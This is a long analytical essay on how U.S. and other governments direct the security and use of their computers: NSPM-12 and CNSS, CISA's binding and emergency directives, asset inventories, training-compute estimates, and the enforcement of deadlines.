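A single official can act faster than a committee. If an intruder is moving through classified networks, four offices should not have to agree on a text before anyone disconnects a machine. A single official is also easier to blame, whereas committee members can blame one another. AFSA's council showed how badly a committee can work when its members are the holders it is supposed to direct. Three of the four CNSS members come from defence and intelligence, and the NSA's director works under the defence secretary, who also has a seat.

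NSPM-12 does not set a voting rule for CNSS, though the rule matters more than the number of seats. If CNSS requires unanimity, the defence department can block any order about its systems, as the Air Force could in 1950. If it decides by majority, four members can split evenly, and the memorandum does not specify whether the chair would break the tie.

The change from 2022 is smaller than it appears. The National Manager already had to coordinate his binding operational directives with the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who both now sit on the committee. The main newcomer to the decision is OMB, which represents the civilian departments. The NSA also keeps considerable influence. It supplies the committee's permanent staff, who work under the defence department's oversight, and the National Manager's interim guidance on commercial encryption can serve as the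 standard without a new CNSS policy.

The NSA sometimes gives advice instead of using its compulsory powers. On 2 December 2026 it urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* links the warning to a theoretical attack that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed two days earlier. Experts thought the attack fell far short of breaking the standards in use. Advice seems reasonable here, because the work involves replacing hardware over years and nobody had shown an immediate danger.

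Dividing the powers by urgency is sensible, but it depends on keeping emergency directives short. The National Manager may issue one in response to a substantial threat or to intelligence that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack these systems. Capable adversaries have that intent most of the time, so the second condition could justify a directive at almost any time. Congress required CISA's emergency directives to carry a duration, and NSM-8 called for similar procedures at the NSA. NSPM-12 contains no such requirement, so an emergency directive could remain in force indefinitely and act as a standing rule without CNSS's approval.

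### The deadlines of 2026

The White House gave CNSS and the National Manager a series of tasks. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) calculates the main deadlines. By 12 July, 30 days after the signing, CNSS had to revise Directive 900, which contains its rules of procedure. By 11 August, it had to publish a plan of priorities to its members and agencies, and the National Manager had to recommend standards for reporting incidents. By 10 September, CNSS had to review all its policies and decide which of the National Manager's binding operational directives to adopt as its own.

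No public report appears to show that CNSS or the National Manager completed any of these tasks. On 4 August, more than three weeks after the new Directive 900 was due, National Law Review was still advising contractors to watch for it. This is weak evidence of delay, because NSPM-12 does not require CNSS to announce its work publicly. It requires a portal where the owners of national security systems can find the committee's guidance, some of it on classified networks.

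Because of this uncertainty, outsiders cannot tell how the committee reaches decisions, since the voting rule would naturally be in Directive 900. The status of the NSA's older orders is also unclear. The memorandum cancelled NSM-8 immediately but required the National Manager to withdraw his binding operational directives only after CNSS had sorted through them, which implies that they stay in force until then. This review does not cover his emergency directives. If everyone used the full time allowed, CNSS would finish cancelling or merging its old policies on 9 December 2026.

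### What a presidential order cannot do

A presidential directive binds departments because their heads answer to the President. It cannot override an Act of Congress or create authority that the law does not provide. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize private steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

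Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue directives about ordinary civilian systems. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary's use of that power is subject to the President's direction, so a President can tell CISA which threats to address first. The President probably could not give the power to the NSA by memorandum, because the statute assigns it to the secretary. For the same reason, NSPM-12 covers only national security systems, even though the same attackers and often the same software threaten both kinds.

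A President also cannot move appropriated money on his own authority, because the Constitution leaves spending to Congress. Congress grants funds to particular accounts for particular purposes and must authorise transfers between them. If CNSS orders every embassy to replace its encryption devices, the State Department has to pay from money that Congress provided for such things, and the President cannot cover a shortfall with funds from the Energy Department's laboratories. An order to switch a device off avoids this problem, so a holder without money for a replacement may have to give up the service.

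Congress also controls the disposal of federal property, and agencies can transfer equipment to one another only under the laws it has passed. A memorandum can direct how a laboratory protects its supercomputer, but it cannot by itself transfer ownership of the machine to the NSA. The government has even less power over a company's own machines, as the steel case suggests, and mostly has to deal with them through contracts.

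These limits barely hinder most security orders, but an official who wanted to build a national pool of computers under one owner would need Congress to authorize it.

### What section 9 takes back

Presidents normally end such documents with clauses that protect existing law. Biden's 2021 order on civilian cybersecurity, reproduced in the U.S. Code, preserved the authority Congress had granted to departments and made everything subject to available funds. NSPM-12 has similar clauses in section 9, but it goes further in ways that could weaken the orders.

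The memorandum must not "implicitly alter or supersede existing authorities". This leaves its express changes intact, such as the end of NSD-42 and the duty to comply with CNSS directives. An agency otherwise keeps any control it already had. Section 9 also denies CNSS and the National Manager any authority to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action. For example, an intelligence agency might use an outdated machine abroad because a modern, well-protected one would reveal who owned it.

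The broadest clause forbids measures that impede the activities of the defence department or the intelligence agencies, or "other activities under provisions of law". NSM-8 had protected only intelligence activities in this way. The new wording covers nearly everything a government computer does. Disconnecting a server always impedes some activity, so an Army command could argue that the memorandum does not allow an order to take a logistics system offline.

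Reading section 9 literally, as forbidding every interruption, would defeat much of NSPM-12, because agencies' duty under section 3 to comply with CNSS directives would then mean little. More plausibly, the issuer must choose a form of protection that lets the work continue, for example by moving it to another machine before the disconnection. But the text does not make this clear, and section 9 does not name anyone to decide.

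The clause will probably matter most in negotiation. NSM-8 let agency heads grant exceptions through a formal procedure, and NSPM-12 has no equivalent section. A holder that wants to avoid an order now has a reason to describe it as an obstacle to its mission. This resembles the Air Force's habit of calling its stations mobile, except that a claim about a mission will often be true.

### The European Union's board

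The problem is harder in the European Union because institutions such as the European Parliament, the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank have no common superior who can give them orders, as a President can give orders to departments. Regulation 2023/2841, which came into force in January 2024, therefore imposes the main duties by law and establishes an Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board, made up of representatives of the institutions and other EU bodies, to supervise them. CERT-EU, the shared cybersecurity service of these bodies, does the technical work for their unclassified systems.

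The duties in the regulation itself are binding under EU law. Each EU body must set up a framework for managing cyber risk, assess how mature its security is, adopt protective measures and draw up a plan. It must also report significant incidents to CERT-EU, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The instruments for dealing with a particular flaw are weaker. CERT-EU can issue a call for action, which urges EU bodies to take specific urgent measures by a set time. Recipients must report how they applied the measures but are not required to take them. The board can issue guidelines and recommendations that CERT-EU proposes. If a body falls short, the board can send it a warning, ask for an audit and eventually recommend that other EU bodies and member states temporarily suspend data flows to it. A suspension could be painful, but it depends on others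 choosing to follow the recommendation.

By the terms used for American agencies, the EU has compulsory standards and a supervisor, but no binding directions about individual systems. Its regulation covers more branches of government, including a parliament and a court, whereas CISA and CNSS can direct only executive agencies. That wider reach comes with less certainty in an emergency. If the PHP flaws appeared on the European Parliament's website, CERT-EU could set a date for the repair and require the Parliament to report what it had done, but the Parliament would still decide whether to take the site offline.

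## Listing the assets and measuring what they can do

Legal power to give orders achieves little if the central authority does not know which machines exist. When CISA told civilian agencies to repair the PHP flaws by 29 October, each agency could patch only the web servers it knew about. A forgotten server would have stayed open to attack, and the agency could have reported in good faith that it had finished. An allocation order needs even more information, because an official who wants to run epidemic models on a laboratory's supercomputer has to know how fast the machine is and whose work it is running.

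### What an inventory should record

Eight entries cover most of what a central authority needs. The example is an unclassified supercomputer that a contractor runs for the Energy Department.

| Entry | What the central authority learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Where to send an order | The Energy Department |
| Operator | Whose staff will carry it out | The contractor |
| Owner | Who may replace or scrap the machine | The Energy Department |
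| Legal category | Whose orders apply | Not a national security system, so CISA's |
| Location | Which building and network it is in | A machine hall and a range of network addresses |
| Capacity | What work it could do | The number and model of its processors |
| Current use | What an order would interrupt | Physics simulations until the end of the month |
| Who can switch it off | Whom to call in an emergency | The contractor's duty engineer |

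The last entry is easy to neglect. Since the contractor's staff hold the passwords, an out-of-date telephone number could cost hours.

Standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology already require agencies to record some of these details, such as manufacturer, model and physical location, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026). These details are useful for security orders, because a flaw affects a particular product. They are less useful for allocation orders, which depend on capacity and current use.

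A complete list would also help any attacker who stole it. That is a good reason to keep classified machines on a separate list, although separate lists make it harder for any one official to see all the assets.

### Asking the holders

The simplest way to list the assets is to ask each agency what it has. In NSPM-12, the White House required every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it each year and make it available to the National Manager. The inventory must include at least how many information systems the agency has in total, how many are national security systems and how many are not.

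These numbers are a weak basis for orders because a system can be one server or a payroll service spread over hundreds of machines. An agency with 50 systems may hold more equipment than one with 500. The National Manager can ask agencies for more information, and holders can supply facts that no scan would find, such as who owns a machine and why it exists, though their records are often poor.

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which looks after the federal government's historical records, had over 25,000 entries on its equipment list when auditors examined the list for the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026). More than 2,500 entries lacked the tag number that identifies a device, and 78 per cent named no user. A blank user field is not always a mistake, since many people may share a server, but the list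 also assigned equipment to people who had left the agency.

Much of the trouble began in 2022, when a support contractor left and handed over incomplete data from its own software. NARA loaded the data without checking it in time. It has since bought its own copy of the software, so it will keep the records when the next contractor leaves. Physical counts and a staff survey did not fill all the gaps. NARA's technology office had also found it simpler to keep equipment under its own name after issuing it to other offices, so the officials nearest to the machines were not formally responsible for them.

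Records of contractor-held equipment can be accurate. GAO's *Air Force Needs to Properly Account for All General Equipment* (2026) found that two Air Force property systems accurately recorded such equipment at selected locations, though it also said the service needed to account properly for all of it.

### Searching the network

Software can find machines that a holder has forgotten. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022) required civilian agencies to run such searches from April 2023, including on systems that others operate for them.

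An agency must run automated discovery every seven days. A scanner tries to contact each address in the agency's range and records which ones answer, or a sensor monitors network traffic for unfamiliar machines. Trying every address works only with IPv4, the older and shorter form of internet address. A single standard network under the newer form, IPv6, has about 1.8 × 10^19 addresses, so a scanner trying a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to cover it.

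Every 14 days, the agency must also start checking the machines it has discovered for known flaws. Where possible, the scanner logs in with special privileges to read which operating system and applications are installed. The agency has 72 hours to begin sending the results to its dashboard. CISA can also request a search for a particular flaw, which the agency must be able to start within 72 hours and report on within seven days.

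GAO described the weekly and two-week cycles as current in May 2026, but they are slow compared with the newest repair deadlines. A server connected just after a scan can go unnoticed for almost a week, while CISA's June 2026 directive allows three days to repair the most dangerous flaws.

The results feed the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, through which the Department of Homeland Security has supplied monitoring tools since 2012. Each agency has a dashboard, and a federal dashboard at CISA draws on all of them. OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 per cent of government-furnished equipment through the programme, but an agency cannot calculate that share without knowing how much equipment it has. An agency that has 10,000 devices but knows of only 8,000 could report 7,200 and claim 90 per cent, although the true share is 72 per cent.

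GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) surveyed 23 large civilian agencies. Officials at 22 of them thought the programme had helped to reduce their exposure to attack, but 16 agencies had problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven had to correct data by hand for their annual security reports, three of them every time. Five found the programme no help at all in managing cloud assets. These are the agencies' own answers, so they indicate how common the problems are but not how many devices the dashboards miss.

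### Surveys for a single purpose

Some questions call for a single thorough search. In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to list and replace edge devices (equipment at the boundary of a network) that their makers no longer supported. Agencies had three months to list the devices and a year to replace those already past their support dates, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Other one-off surveys were GAO's count of military cyber organisations and the search for computing resources for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science.

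A 2018 law generally bars agencies from buying telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei and other companies linked to China. GAO reported that six departments looking for such equipment had all searched their hardware inventories and scanned their networks. Three also checked purchase records, but only the defence department searched physically. The methods complement one another because a scan may miss classified networks and equipment that is switched off, and a purchase record does not show where a device is now.

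Four of the departments found no such equipment connected to their networks. The defence department found three devices and blocked outside access to them while it arranged their removal. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because some manufacturers would not disclose their suppliers, and a device under an acceptable brand might contain parts from a banned company.

### Canada's incomplete lists

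A central inventory can take a long time to complete, as it has in Canada. Shared Services Canada runs much of the federal government's computing, and Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE), the signals intelligence agency, helps defend it. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025) found that neither had a complete list of the equipment used by the bodies it served. Shared Services Canada therefore did not fully know which of its own networks and systems needed repairs or were no longer supported by their manufacturers.

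CSE had sensors on about 770,000 devices at the end of September 2024. There was no reliable total for all government devices, so the Office of the Auditor General of Canada could say only that "an unknown number" lacked sensors. In August 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets government security policy, told 85 federal bodies to confirm by mid-November that all their devices had sensors. That work was still going on when the audit period ended.

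In November 2017, Shared Services Canada began a project to build a complete inventory of its devices. The budget was 174.8 million Canadian dollars and the deadline was September 2024, but officials later expected to need until at least 2027. Changes in the department's requirements caused some of the delay. On that schedule, the inventory would take about ten years to build, and most of the equipment it had to describe would not have existed when the work began.

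Better lists would not by themselves prevent delays in sharing information. During one serious attack, CSE urgently needed information that Shared Services Canada already had, but requesting and sending it took seven days because the two organizations had not finished agreeing on how to share such information.

### Escaping by changing the label

A holder can report every machine and still escape central direction by putting its machines in a different category, as the Air Force did when it called its listening stations mobile. A civilian department today could label an ordinary system a national security system and so remove it from CISA's authority. The department would then have to obey CNSS, but CNSS might not have issued an order matching CISA's.

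The three numbers in NSPM-12 can reveal such a move. Suppose a department reports 200 systems, including 20 national security systems, and a year later reports 200 again, including 45 national security systems. Unless it retired 25 ordinary systems and built 25 national security ones, it has relabelled some. It may have done so honestly, because a system began to handle classified information or because the old label was wrong. The totals do not show whether it did, but an overseer can ask about each of the 25 if every system has a permanent number and the inventory keeps earlier labels.

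Comparing lists from different authorities can also reveal assets that none of them has accounted for, such as a server that appears in purchase records but in neither CISA's data nor the inventory of national security systems. The White House told CNSS to set up a working group by 11 August 2026 to sort out which systems in civilian agencies count as national security systems. The group's remit excludes the defence department and the intelligence agencies.

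Less formal labels have similar effects. CISA's scanning rule exempts air-gapped networks, which have no physical connection to others, but CISA (2022) warned that agencies wrongly describe many networks as air-gapped. Software barriers inside a connected network do not qualify. NARA left government mobile phones out of its definition of sensitive property, although federal rules include communications equipment. Its technology staff still tracked the phones, but the stricter controls for sensitive property did not apply. A wrong label leaves the same gap whether it is careless or deliberate, and neither CISA nor NARA's inspector general accused anyone of choosing a label to avoid an order.

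Canadian data give some idea of how much a federal body's legal category affects its use of central services. Treasury Board policy required 85 of the country's 204 federal bodies to use CSE's sensors and a central internet service. All 85 used the sensors, and 63 used the internet service. Of the 119 exempt bodies, 76 used the sensors and 24 used the internet service. The comparison exaggerates the rule's effect, because the 85 included most large departments, which may have been more likely to use the services anyway. Some exempt bodies told the Office of the Auditor General of Canada that joining could threaten the independence of state-owned corporations, so an exemption can have a purpose besides sparing a body the work of joining.

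### From chips to training compute

A central authority that allocates computing has to measure what the machines can do, although counting them is enough for many security orders. For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers do most of this arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for the purpose, such as graphics processors.

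An accelerator has a peak speed in operations per second. Multiplying that speed by the number of accelerators gives the peak speed of the whole machine. Real training runs more slowly, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so the next step is to multiply by the share of the peak that the machine achieves. Multiplying by the duration in seconds gives the total:

training compute = accelerators × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

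Ten thousand accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would have a combined peak of 10^19 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 1.04 × 10^25 operations over thirty days (2,592,000 seconds).

The formula multiplies its factors, so a 10 per cent error in any one of them produces a 10 per cent error in the answer. The table changes one factor at a time.

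| Factor | Estimate | Possible true value | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 | 9,000, because 1,000 entries are duplicates | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Peak operations per second | 10^15 | 5 × 10^14, because the list gives the wrong peak | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Share of peak achieved | 40 per cent | 30 per cent | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Time | 30 days | 25 days, because of breakdowns | 8.6 × 10^24 |

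If all four errors occur together, the true total is 2.9 × 10^24, or 28 per cent of the estimate. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, an inventory that omits a tenth of the accelerators roughly offsets an estimate of running time that is a tenth too long.

Manufacturers quote several peak speeds for the same chip, depending on how many digits of precision each calculation keeps, and halving the precision often doubles the peak. The share achieved must refer to the same peak used in the estimate. A chip that reaches 40 per cent of its higher-precision peak reaches only 20 per cent of a lower-precision peak twice as high, so multiplying the lower-precision peak by 40 per cent doubles the estimated speed.

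An inventory can give the number of accelerators and their peak speed, but the share of that speed achieved and the running time have to come from the operator's logs. Without the logs, the central authority can calculate only an upper limit. The machine in the example could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, running at peak speed without interruption.

The size of the largest possible training run also depends on how the accelerators are connected, not just on how many the holders have in total. Accelerators training one model together must exchange data constantly, and a slow connection between two sites leaves them idle. Two laboratories with 5,000 accelerators each may therefore be much less useful for one large run than a single laboratory with 10,000, so the entry for capacity should describe these connections.

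## Issuing an order and getting it carried out

Once a central authority knows which machines exist, it can order their holders to protect them. Issuing an order involves finding evidence of a threat, drafting the order, consulting the people it affects and sending it out. The holders then do the work and report on it, and the authority checks their reports and closes the order. CISA and its predecessor in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have issued such orders to civilian agencies since 2015, so there is a record of which stages cause trouble.

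### From a threat to a draft

DHS first wrote down its procedure in 2017, and GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) describes five steps. Officials choose a topic, often from scans of agency networks, and decide whether it needs a compulsory order. They draft the directive, ask OMB, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others to comment, and submit it to CISA's director for approval. They notify agencies by email and telephone within 24 hours of the signature. While the agencies do the work, CISA scans their systems and sends them scorecards. It then closes the directive, normally after confirming that every agency has met every requirement.

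GAO compared this procedure with what DHS did. It examined five of the eight directives issued by April 2019. These five required agencies to repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems, secure network equipment, remove products made by the Russian company Kaspersky, protect email and websites, and protect their most important systems. GAO also studied in depth 12 agencies chosen at random from those that spent over $30 million on cybersecurity in 2017. The 12 included the Treasury, NASA, the Tennessee Valley Authority and DHS itself. The spending threshold excluded small agencies, which probably find orders hardest to carry out.

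DHS often consulted other agencies too late. The law requires it to consult NIST so that directives don't conflict with the standards agencies already follow. NIST officials told GAO that DHS often contacted them only one or two weeks before issuing a directive and did not always use their technical comments. That left little time to find and fix conflicts. If a directive required a setting that a NIST standard prohibited, an agency could not comply with both. DHS also failed to involve the General Services Administration early, although that agency arranges many of the contracts through which others buy cybersecurity services.

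CISA issued binding operational directive BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026 in response to attackers who had started using AI to find flaws and exploit them before agencies installed the updates. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security the week before, and CISA officials described the directive as one of the order's first results, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

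CyberScoop reported that CISA discussed the proposed deadlines with a few agencies beforehand and analysed the flaws at one large agency, which CISA did not name. About 1 per cent of those flaws would have needed repair within three days, and more than 60 per cent could have waited for the next upgrade. Results from one agency are weak evidence for a rule that binds about a hundred. Even 1 per cent can be a lot of work, since an agency with 50,000 unrepaired flaws would have 500 urgent ones.

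### The deadlines in BOD 26-04

The directive revoked two earlier ones, ExecutiveGov reported. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered flaws in systems reachable from the internet and had replaced the first directive of 2015. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The catalogue continues, but whether a flaw is listed in it is now one of four factors that determine the deadline. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks.

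Agencies check the catalogue and ask whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the attack can be automated, and whether an attacker would gain total or only partial control. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 combinations of answers, which lead to five possible outcomes.

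| Deadline | Flaws in the catalogue | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Total control, if the machine is open to the internet or the attack can be automated | None |
| 3 days | Partial control, if the machine is open to the internet and the attack can be automated | Total control, if the machine is open to the internet and the attack can be automated |
| 14 days | All the rest | Machine open to the internet, with either total control or an automated attack |
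| 60 days | None | Machine open to the internet, with neither; or a closed machine with an automated attack |
| Next major upgrade | None | Closed machine, and no automated attack |

Evidence of real attacks weighs heavily in setting deadlines. Agencies never get more than 14 days to fix a flaw in the catalogue, even on an internal machine where it gives an attacker little. But the evidence need not show much damage. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear when CISA set the PHP deadline, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If CISA waited for proof of successful attacks, it would issue its orders too late to prevent them.

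An agency can sometimes extend a deadline by taking a machine off the internet. If a flaw outside the catalogue gives an attacker total control and can be exploited automatically, disconnecting the machine extends the deadline from three days to 60. If the same flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at three days and the agency must still look for intruders. This seems sensible, because somebody may have broken in before the machine was disconnected.

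Agencies need reliable answers to the four questions. In *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA promises to answer three of them for every publicly numbered flaw and leaves agencies to determine which machines are exposed. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says that CISA's risk data covers only 45.8 per cent of numbered flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing assessments, so his figure warrants some caution. If he is right, agencies must judge for themselves how easily attackers could automate the exploitation of more than half of numbered flaws and how much control they would gain.

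The directive concentrates on the edge of the network. *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes CISA's reasoning that intruders who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and badly chosen settings. Faster updates to internal machines would do little about either. However, an internal flaw may stay open until the next upgrade, and an intruder who gets past the edge can use it.

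CISA phased in the duties. Agencies had to start tracking catalogue flaws immediately, revise their repair procedures within 60 days and meet all the deadlines within 180 days, by 7 December 2026. The PHP deadline fell earlier, presumably because the duty to repair catalogue flaws never lapsed.

### Looking for intruders after a repair

An update fixes a flaw but does not remove an attacker who has already exploited it. For the most dangerous flaws in the catalogue, BOD 26-04 therefore requires a forensic triage, a quick check of whether someone has compromised the machine. CISA's guidance suggests a timetable, set out by Inside Privacy, that starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue.

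| Time since listing | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team and set up communications that an intruder cannot read |
| 2 to 24 hours | Save evidence, starting with data in memory, and then install the update |
| 6 to 24 hours | Begin to isolate affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
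| 24 to 48 hours | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
| 48 to 72 hours | Write a report with a timeline and decide whether to escalate |

The order of the steps matters because switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an attack. An administrator who installs the update and restarts the server within an hour meets the deadline but may destroy the evidence.

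The requirements are less precise than these recommended practices. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the triage requirement vague and predicts that most agencies will search their logs for known signs of the attack. Such a search can miss an intruder who uses a new method. A full investigation would find more but take longer, and few agencies have the specialists to carry out several at once.

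### Whether three days is realistic

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, he also offered CISA's help with triage. By then, severe cuts to civilian agencies' budgets and staff had left fewer people to do the work.

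Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, welcomed the published criteria because agencies had never known why one flaw had a deadline of a day and another a week. But he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. IANS Research says most well-run companies allow themselves longer. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the deadlines as "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws for which no update exists.

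The three days include weekends. The PHP order ran from a Monday to a Thursday, so staff could carry it out on normal working days. An order issued on the Friday before a Monday public holiday would expire on the holiday.

Some agencies will probably miss the deadline, as critics say, but the deadline still makes sense. An attacker who can automate an attack will not wait two weeks, and a repair made late, on the fifth day, is better than one made on time on the fourteenth. The risk is that agencies get used to missing deadlines and stop treating them as compulsory.

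### An emergency directive compared

BOD 26-04 is a standing rule that applies to each new flaw, whereas Emergency Directive 26-03, the February 2026 order on Cisco equipment, dealt with one threat. Attackers were exploiting a flaw that gave them administrator access without a password and scored the maximum 10 on the usual severity scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*.

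| Stage | BOD 26-04 | Emergency Directive 26-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attackers are getting faster in general | Attacks on one product are under way |
| Preparation | Talks with a few agencies about deadlines | CISA's own forensic work, with help from foreign partners |
| Action | Repair flaws in order of risk | List the devices, save evidence, update, hunt for intruders and rebuild devices they control |
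| Deadline | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | A series of dates up to 23 March 2026 |
| Reports | Regular data on flaws and exposed machines | An inventory, logs and progress reports |

The emergency order gave CISA much more information by requiring agencies to send their logs to a central store, where CISA's investigators could compare activity across departments. An agency might ignore a single strange login, but CISA could notice the same login in five agencies and recognise a campaign.

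It also required more work from CISA's own staff. DHS was in a partial shutdown because Congress had not funded it, and CISA's acting director said in HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* that the people running the response were working without pay. CISA could collect evidence this way for one product for a few weeks, but hardly for every flaw in its catalogue.

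### Checking the reports and closing the order

The best evidence that binding orders work comes from the 2015 directive, which gave agencies 30 days to repair critical flaws that DHS found by scanning their internet-facing systems. By 2017 agencies were repairing 87 per cent of these flaws on time. Over the four years to May 2019, they met the deadline for about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws, or 69 per cent. The figures are fairly trustworthy because DHS checked the repairs itself.

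It is harder to judge how much of this was due to the order. The 30-day limit was new in 2015, so there is no earlier compliance rate to compare with the 87 per cent. DHS also sent each agency a weekly list of its flaws, and agencies might have acted on the lists without a compulsory deadline. But agencies were probably not ignoring the directive, since compliance rose to 87 per cent under it.

GAO found that DHS's checks were much weaker for directives whose results it could not see from outside. DHS verified agencies' reports on some directives but not others, and it had no strategy for deciding which claims to check. Agencies reported progress in protecting more than 11,000 network devices by October 2018, but an agency's own report is weaker evidence than a scan.

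DHS also fell behind on its own part of the work. The 2018 directive required it to lead detailed assessments of the most important systems, but it completed only 61 of 142 in the 2018 financial year and 73 of 142 in the next. Its performance measure counted whether agencies fixed the weaknesses within 30 days, so an agency could appear to have failed even if it followed DHS's procedure, which let it submit a plan for repairs that would take longer.

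GAO recommended that DHS decide when to consult NIST and others, develop a risk-based strategy for checking selected reports, correct the performance measure, and set a schedule for fixing the assessment programme. DHS accepted all four recommendations. DHS and NIST had already begun to meet regularly by the time GAO published.

Later directives have reduced CISA's reliance on agencies' word. CISA's *BOD 22-01* required agencies to report automatically through the federal dashboard, and from October 2022 those not yet doing so had to update their figures every two weeks. IANS Research reports that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans them, and BOD 26-04 ordered them to remove the blocks immediately. Agencies must also confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they use, and those that do not report automatically must send CISA a list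 of their publicly reachable machines every seven days.

These changes help most with internet-facing machines. CISA cannot scan an internal server from outside, so it relies on the agency's monitoring tools and often faulty inventories. Recent compliance figures are also less useful than the old ones, because Verizon's figures for catalogue flaws cover organisations in general and measure complete repair rather than whether deadlines were met.

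Closing an order can take years. DHS closed the Kaspersky directive after ten months but took two and a half years to close the one on network equipment. CISA's public list, *Cybersecurity Directives*, still did not mark either as closed at the end of 2024. A new security chief who relied on the list would have prepared reports that were no longer required.

### How military orders differ

The defence department's orders go through similar stages, but it is clearer who has to carry them out. Each area of the department's network has a commander or director responsible for all of it. When the Cyber Defense Command orders a repair, that person passes the order down, collects the answers and reports the result. In a civilian department, the law holds the head of the department responsible, but the work falls to a chief information officer, who may have little control over its bureaus' budgets.

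A military commander also risks more by ignoring an order, because disobedience can lead to dismissal from the post or punishment under military law. Civilian directors of defence agencies are generally not subject to military law, though they answer to the defence secretary.

Inspectors test whether units have done what they reported. For years they used the Command Cyber Readiness Inspection, which measured sites largely against technical checklists. In March 2024, the joint headquarters that then defended the network replaced it with the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment, which gives more weight to the routes attackers commonly use and the missions that an attack would harm.

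An inspection can reveal problems no scan would detect, such as an unlocked equipment room or a night shift that doesn't know whom to call. But inspectors cannot be everywhere, and a site that knows they are coming can prepare. Civilian agencies have auditors and CISA's scans, but no comparable command that both gives the orders and inspects every major part of the network.

The military model also has a drawback. A commander ordered to update a ship's computers and to sail the next morning has to delay one of the two. Making one person responsible reveals the conflict, but someone more senior still has to decide which order comes first.

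### Why missed deadlines are hard to punish

CISA cannot fine a department or dismiss its officials. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes. When Congress created these directives in 2014, a Senate committee expected OMB to continue enforcing security policy, partly through its power over budgets.

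Budget cuts are a poor way to enforce an order. Suppose a department misses a deadline because its payment system runs on servers too old for the required update, and new ones would cost $5 million. If OMB punishes the department by cutting its technology budget, the department is even less able to buy the servers. The cut would also come in a later financial year, and it would hurt the people waiting for payments most.

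When funding lapsed for 35 days in the government shutdown of 2018–19, the share of critical flaws repaired within the deadline fell. DHS officials blamed the shutdown. They had an interest in blaming an outside cause because GAO was auditing their programme, but their explanation is plausible, since staff on unpaid leave cannot install updates.

Giving the department an extra $5 million solves the immediate problem but creates a bad incentive. A department that replaced its servers on time by postponing a new office system gets nothing, so next time it will have a reason to wait for a rescue. Lending the department specialists weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because an agency gains little by staying exposed just to receive a visit from CISA's engineers. A loan that the department repays from later budgets would also reduce the reward for delay, but not eliminate it.

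The remaining pressure to comply comes mostly from embarrassment. Agency leaders can see how they are doing on CISA's scorecards, and OMB can raise a bad result with a department's head. Members of Congress can demand explanations in public, and GAO carried out its 2020 audit at the request of three House members. This pressure works best on officials who care about their reputations and expect to be in office when the criticism arrives.

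However, publicity has to wait for the repair, because attackers could use a list of departments that have not fixed a flaw to choose targets. In the meantime, CISA can brief congressional committees privately, but that puts less pressure on an agency than a newspaper article. The threat of disconnection is stronger. An agency's leaders can disconnect a sufficiently dangerous server until its owner installs the update, which gives the owner a strong reason to hurry, but they can't easily do this to a system that pays pensions.

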